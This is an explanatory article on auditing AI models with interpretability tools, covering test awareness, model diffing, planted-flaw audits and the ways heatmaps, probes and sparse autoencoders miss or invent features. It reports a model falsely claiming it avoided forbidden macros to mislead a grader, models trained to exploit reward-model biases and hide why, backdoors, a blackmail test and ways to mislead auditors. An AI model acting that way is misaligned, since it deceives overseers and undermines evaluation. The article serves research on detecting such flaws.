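A finding from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, depends even more on the descriptions. The task forbade macros, a kind of shorthand in code, but the model used one and added a line stating that it had not. Anyone can read the false line. According to the descriptions, the model added it to mislead the grader, but no separate experiment tested this motive.

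### When a model takes a situation for a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Opus 4.6 resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model did not resort to blackmail and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the descriptions of its activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

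An NLA generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation vector, so the researchers estimated how often transcripts showed awareness of a test by sampling 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a clear reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

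Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports how often a model showed awareness of being tested. In a test of whether it does damage while writing code, the model showed this awareness in 16% of transcripts, although it never wrote that it might be in a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1% for ordinary conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

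These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one flagged description out of 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If the grading model wrongly flagged only one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would be counted as aware by mistake. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat that 4% as a rough noise floor. Ten of the 16 tests exceeded 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The method can also miss awareness that the model does express in writing. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a reading of the model's text did, because 50 tokens out of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. The percentages are useful for comparing one test with another, but they don't measure how often the model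 takes a situation for a test.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model is aware of being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure of this awareness changed as expected. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like real requests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven. They also used pairs of prompts to compute a direction for "this is a test" in the model's activations. On six tests, measured awareness rose when they added this direction to the activations and fell when they subtracted it.

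Both checks leave some doubt. The rewriting also removed the exam format, so the measure would have fallen even if the model had only recognised an exam question, without concluding that it was being tested. Adding the direction puts information about tests into the activations that the NLA reads. The checks make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as inventions. They show that the model encodes signs of a test, but not that these signs make it behave better.

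Only the second point affects whether a test result is valid. A developer can check it by comparing the model's behavior on the original and rewritten prompts, or with and without the test direction. If the model destroys files equally rarely in both conditions, the original result is more credible, even though the model was aware of the test. If it destroys files more often when the signs of a test are weaker, and a random direction has no such effect, the original result was too optimistic.

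### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

NLAs are most useful when a developer already has a puzzling transcript. A developer who worries that fine-tuning has added something unwanted can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron has a counterpart in the same position. If retraining had raised the cow classifier's weight on grass from 0.4 to 2, the comparison would show that change without needing any pictures.

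Shone and Dunlap applied this to language models deliberately trained to have flaws. Some had a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, the problem GRASP prevented, in which harmful answers spread to unrelated questions. Others showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to that trait. Comparing neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in such models. Fine-tuning had reused functions that neurons already had in the base model, so an auditor may learn more by examining familiar neurons whose weights have changed than by searching for entirely new features.

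The comparison also exposed a problem with unlearning, a kind of training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget material on cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. If so, a low score on questions about cyberattacks is weak evidence that the model cannot answer them when asked in a different way.

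If the developer has labelled examples, a trained classifier is usually still better than neurons at recognising harmful text. Without labelled examples, neurons are worth trying, since the ones Shone and Dunlap selected generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages. Neurons are also useful for changing a model's behaviour, because adding their output vectors to the activations steered models about as well as trained methods did.

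Researchers can't always switch off a flaw they can detect. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the activations along a direction from a probe that Anthropic had proposed for catching such models. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't know the trigger.

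Comparing models can also suggest differences that don't exist. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* uses a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, which gives each feature one direction per model. A feature whose direction has almost no length in the base model seems to exist only in the fine-tuned one. In a small Gemma 2 model, thousands of features looked specific to the chat version, but most were not. A better check is to turn a feature up or down and see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic compared models from different companies and found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that controls how readily the model asserts American superiority, with no counterpart in the Chinese model used for comparison. We can't tell from this whether Meta trained the behaviour on purpose or the model absorbed it from its data.

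A flaw that was already in the base model will not appear in any comparison with it.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

When researchers plant a flaw, they know the right answer and can count how often an auditor finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on invented documents about a study from Oxford. The study listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, which score answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that all these behaviors came from the model exploiting what it had learned about reward models.

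According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts when they could talk to the model and use an NLA. Without the NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

The verbaliser started as a copy of the flawed model, so its references to the Oxford study may have come from its own weights instead of the activations. The weights cannot be the whole explanation, because an NLA trained on a later layer started with the same weights and did not produce references to reward models.

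At a success rate of 13%, ten independent audits would have a 75% chance of finding the cause at least once, but the developer would still need to work out which of the ten reports, if any, was right. Access to the training data helped much more when auditors could search only the documents from the first stage of training. They found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Auditors who also had data from later stages did worse, because they mostly searched the later data.

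Simple questioning can also beat tools that read activations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and in each pair one received a stronger form of training against confessing. The auditor, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Every auditor could chat with the model, and most had one extra tool:

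| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many automatic prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

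The three best tools use only the model's text. They work well because a helper model writes a large and varied set of prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques scored 34.5–35.0%, no better than chatting with the model.

Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could provide accurate hints and still not help, because the auditor used it too rarely, could not tell the hints from noise, or failed to turn them into a guess.

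These results don't show whether NLAs work better than questioning, because *AuditBench* appeared three months before the NLA study and did not include NLAs, and the two experiments define success differently. The 12–15% also calls for caution, because flaws learned from documents were the easiest to find in *AuditBench*, and the model with the Oxford study had learned from documents too. Real flaws may come from rewarded behaviour that no document describes, and so may be harder to find.

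Questioning a model can also miss things. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the models failed to detect a planted loyalty unless they already knew whom it served.

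## How often do these methods miss flaws or report false ones?

Nobody knows how many shortcuts a real classifier relies on, so researchers can't count how many a search has missed. Instead, they plant a known cue in a classifier and test whether people or software can find it, as in the audits of language models with planted flaws. To measure false alarms, they apply the same methods to networks that cannot have learned the feature in question.

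### Planted cues that people overlooked

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small classifier on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The classifier distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without any animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. Heatmaps meant to show which pixels drove its predictions correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

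Heatmaps didn't reliably lead people to reject a flawed classifier. The researchers asked 54 participants to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't recommend it for sale) to 5 (definitely do). A classifier that relied on backgrounds got a median of 2 or 3, depending on the type of heatmap, and a sound one got 3 or 4. Most participants noticed that the faulty classifier's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants more firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. People can't spot a shortcut this way on ordinary pictures, because the classifier still labels them correctly.

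*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the harder case in which the developer doesn't know what to look for. The study used three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each training set consisted of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs, and the cue appeared in only one class. A model counted as faulty if adding the cue to pictures of other classes made it assign over 85% of them to the cue's class.

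TCAV, which scores the influence of concepts chosen by the developer, detected the tag and the stripes when they were among those concepts. When they weren't, its scores for the other concepts did not differ significantly from those for a sound model. None of the methods reliably detected the blur, even when the researchers tested for it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a faulty dog-breed classifier. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

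| Explanation shown | Told about possible cues | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 2 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the model. The explanations lowered the rating from people who had not been told about the cues, but only to the middle of the scale. Showing people influential training pictures lowered their rating of a sound model just as much, so general suspicion may explain some of the effect.

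*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares all types of explanation on one scale and argues, more hopefully, that some may work for unknown cues. However, many experiments make the task too easy. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that they often show people only pictures that contain the flaw, whereas a developer has to find such a picture first. Finding one is hardest when the cue is rare, and *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) says that methods that summarise a whole dataset frequently miss rare cues.

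### Triggers that appear in no test picture

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) studied cues that are missing from the developer's data. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four were small stickers, such as a smiley face, four were textures applied to the whole picture, and four were ordinary objects. The network could then label a photograph containing a fork as "cicada". The researchers had to alter only one training picture in 3,000 for each sticker or texture, and about one in 1,500 for each object.

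Nine methods then generated pictures meant to reveal the triggers. 1,000 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Even with the best single method, people were right less than half the time, and no method helped them identify the textures. Combining the pictures from all nine gave the best average, though not by a significant margin. The researchers also tested 16 heatmap methods on pictures that contained a trigger, and most did little or no better at locating it than a program that only finds edges.

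Two of the nine methods are similar to a search for hidden features. For each trigger, Casper and colleagues chose the ten neurons in the layer before the output that most raised the wrong class's score, and used both methods to generate a picture for each neuron. These pictures helped people less than pictures generated for the class score, probably because a network recognises a trigger through several neurons together and because many of the ten pictures showed something irrelevant.

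Casper and colleagues caution that 12 triggers and one style of questionnaire are a narrow basis for conclusions. They also expect real flaws to be harder to find, because planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations. Developers, unlike the people who answered the questionnaire, don't start with a list of eight candidates.

These experiments are several years old, and none of them included sparse autoencoders or agents that run their own experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) tested such an agent on 130 object detectors with known cues, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. The agent proposes a cue, generates pictures with and without it, and tries again if the scores don't match its prediction. The agent described the cues better than methods that didn't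 check their own conclusions.

The agent had more trouble with detectors that used two cues. It found both cues in four of five cases when the detector needed both, but in only one of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. If the cow classifier accepted either grass or a fence as evidence of a cow, a developer who found only the grass feature could remove it, think the problem was solved, and release a classifier that still relies on fences. The agent works only from pictures and scores, and each detector in the test combines two separate networks, so the result doesn't show how well a search of hidden features would do.

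*Peel, Don't Whack* (November 2026) describes an automated search for shortcuts in the pictures a classifier has trouble with. In its first round, the search confirmed every known shortcut in one or two of three datasets, depending on the run. Under a more lenient scoring rule, it did so in two or three. The strict rule had rejected the plural "watermarks". Some of the misses came from the set-up. One component, which summarised captions, could never name gender as a shortcut because its instructions excluded the identity of the object. In another dataset, the classifier made at most five errors per class on the available pictures, so the search had almost nothing to work with.

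### Cues that the model never used

A method can also report a cue that the model ignores. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely heatmaps resembled a map that highlighted only the planted tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For the simplest type of heatmap on dog photographs, the score was 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that hardly responded to it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have used that to tell which model they had.

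Probes and concept vectors have a related problem, caused by the pictures used for the audit. If a cow classifier encodes only shape, a probe could still "detect" grass with 95% accuracy on the development pictures, because cow shapes and grass are either both present or both absent in 95% of them.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated this on skin-cancer classifiers. They trained a VGG-16 network on pictures in which the rim of a microscope lens never appeared, so the network could not have learned to use it. They then audited the network on pictures with the rim added, pairing it more and more often with melanoma. As the correlation between the two rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the rim rose to as much as 12% of the total for all the concepts tested. Concept vectors gave the rim high scores at every correlation.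 The importance that one type of concept vector assigned to a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the set of audit pictures.

Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, considers all the concepts at once and divides the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the label, and an unexplained share. When two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON credits it to the one that contributes more. It assigned less than 1% of the variance to the lens and the timestamp in the last two layers of these networks. When they trained networks that did rely on the lens, its share of the output score rose with the strength of the shortcut, up to 43% of the total for the concepts tested.

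A large unexplained share is a sign that the list of concepts may be missing something. But a concept's share of the variance doesn't measure its influence on the predictions. Shape and grass vary equally in the toy classifier's last layer, although grass decides every answer. If shape and grass matched in every audit picture, ICON would also have no sound basis for dividing the variance between them.

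Warnings are less reliable when shortcuts are rare. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method that flags predictions that rely unusually heavily on either the image or the text. At one setting, the method detected 81.0% of planted text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets. At those rates, if 2% of predictions relied on a shortcut, only 20–27% of the flagged predictions would be among them.

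### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent activity related to the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. It collects studies in which heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

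The proposed remedy is a statistical test. The developer applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on BERT, with probes that separate positive from negative film reviews. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. In a third experiment, on another language model, probes for the location of named places did clearly better on the final layers than on the randomised copies.

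Probes do well on random networks because much of the information is already in the input and survives a pass through random layers. For example, a probe for grass would probably work on an untrained cow classifier because the green pixels would survive. A trained classifier could still rely on grass, since it can give a large weight to a feature that any random network would also encode.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of control on SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. A second language model then wrote a label for each feature and used the label to predict where the feature would be active. In the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.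 But features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A label such as "the word *grass*" can therefore be accurate without revealing anything the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the results from random networks as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. Suppose two neurons both detect grass, and the network reports grass if either is active. One developer ablates everything except the first neuron and finds it sufficient, and another finds the same for the second. Both results are correct, so this kind of ablation can't decide between the two explanations. Switching on the first neuron for a picture without grass would rule out the explanation based on the second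 neuron alone, because the network would report grass and that explanation doesn't predict it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate rival explanations.

The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on the flexibility of probes, are themselves statistical controls, introduced one at a time. This is its response to the objection that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them.

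### Trained autoencoders against near-random ones

A random network is a drastic comparison. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They used three baselines:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the SAE's directions stay at their random starting values.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stay random.
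- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

Everything else trains normally. If a high score showed that an SAE had found the model's own features, a fully trained SAE should beat these baselines easily. The headline results were close:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
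| Interpretability (accuracy of predictions from a written label) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing (recognising a concept from one feature) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (changing one fact and leaving others alone) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for a developer, because an intervention is supposed to be the stronger kind of evidence. A successful edit shows that changing these activations changes the output, but not that the SAE divides them up the way the model does. The probing result occurs because, with 73,728 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Finding one that tracks grass is therefore weak evidence that the model has a grass feature.

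The comparison is less damaging than the table suggests, because the reconstruction and causal editing figures come from the soft-frozen baseline, which still has plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned, while two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines explained only 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance and scored about 0.57–0.63 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

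Their second experiment is more relevant to missed flaws. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common. A watermark that appears in one picture out of a thousand is the sort of feature such an SAE would leave out, with little effect on its reconstruction score.

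Developers could use Spurious Correlation Removal, a test in the standard SAEBench set, to choose an SAE for finding shortcuts. It trains a probe on biased data, for instance with only male doctors, then ablates the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the score fell during training for two of four SAEs at the usual setting. On artificial data with known features, the score was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when the test ablated many features. Chanin recommends against using this test. The most reliable measure was a probing test with 113 datasets, but even that did not easily distinguish similar SAEs.

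### Features that change from run to run

Training an SAE starts from random values, and different starting values can produce different features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how many features reappear when only the starting values change. About 64% reappeared with up to 64 features active at a time, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. A developer with a single SAE can still estimate which features would reappear. Six statistics from one training run, including how crowded the directions around a feature are, predicted this with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for how often the feature is active.

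These percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter measure as well as one that counts a feature as paired if some direction in the other run has a cosine above 0.7 with it, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Two random directions in a large layer would almost never be that close, but two features 46 degrees apart can still respond to noticeably different pictures.

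Unstable features may matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. As a group, however, they reflected structure that recurred across runs. For example, a layer might store the colour of grass as a position in a plane, from green to yellow. One run could divide that range into two features and another into three, so no single "dry grass" feature would reappear, although both runs would cover the same plane. A developer who suspects that the network relies on grass should therefore ablate the whole group of grass features. Discarding every unstable feature would be risky, because a rare shortcut could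 be among them.

Dictionary size and feature absorption, described earlier, also affect which features a developer sees. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies in which SAE features transferred poorly to new tasks, so a label checked on one set of farms needs to be checked again on a new set.

*Aligned Training* (2026) improved training so that separate runs agreed more closely, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It also disputes an earlier remedy, archetypal SAEs, attributing their apparent stability to runs that started from the same values. Even if runs agreed perfectly, their features could still be wrong, since every run could merge cows and grass if the training pictures encouraged it.

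Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small changes to an input can alter what an SAE appears to find in a language model, while barely changing the model's own activations. Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can similarly alter heatmaps and other visualisations while barely changing the network's behaviour.

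### When a search finds nothing

A developer who tries many methods and settings will eventually find one that gives the expected answer. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations, guards against this by setting its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules in advance. Its researchers wrote them into code and stored a timestamped fingerprint of that code before training any of the networks used for the final test. The developer of the cow classifier could do the same before looking at pictures from a new farm.

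Planting cues can also help estimate what share of them an audit finds. The developer trains copies of the classifier to rely on 20 known cues in total, and a colleague who doesn't know the cues runs the full audit. If the colleague finds all 20, the developer can be 95% confident that the audit finds at least 86% of such cues. If the colleague misses two, that figure drops to about 72%. Both figures apply only to cues like the planted ones, and the developer can plant only cues that somebody has thought of.

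One clear example can prove that a shortcut exists, but proving that none exists would require examining every feature the network could use, including combinations of features and features that no available picture activates. For example, a neuron that responds only to a certain sticker stays at zero throughout an audit if the sticker never appears. Its output weight may look suspicious, but the developer has no photographs that show what it detects, and the experiments with planted triggers show that generated pictures often fail to reveal it. If developers list the layers they searched, the cues they planted and found, and the share of the classifier's behaviour that the named features explain, readers can at least see which shortcuts the search could have missed.
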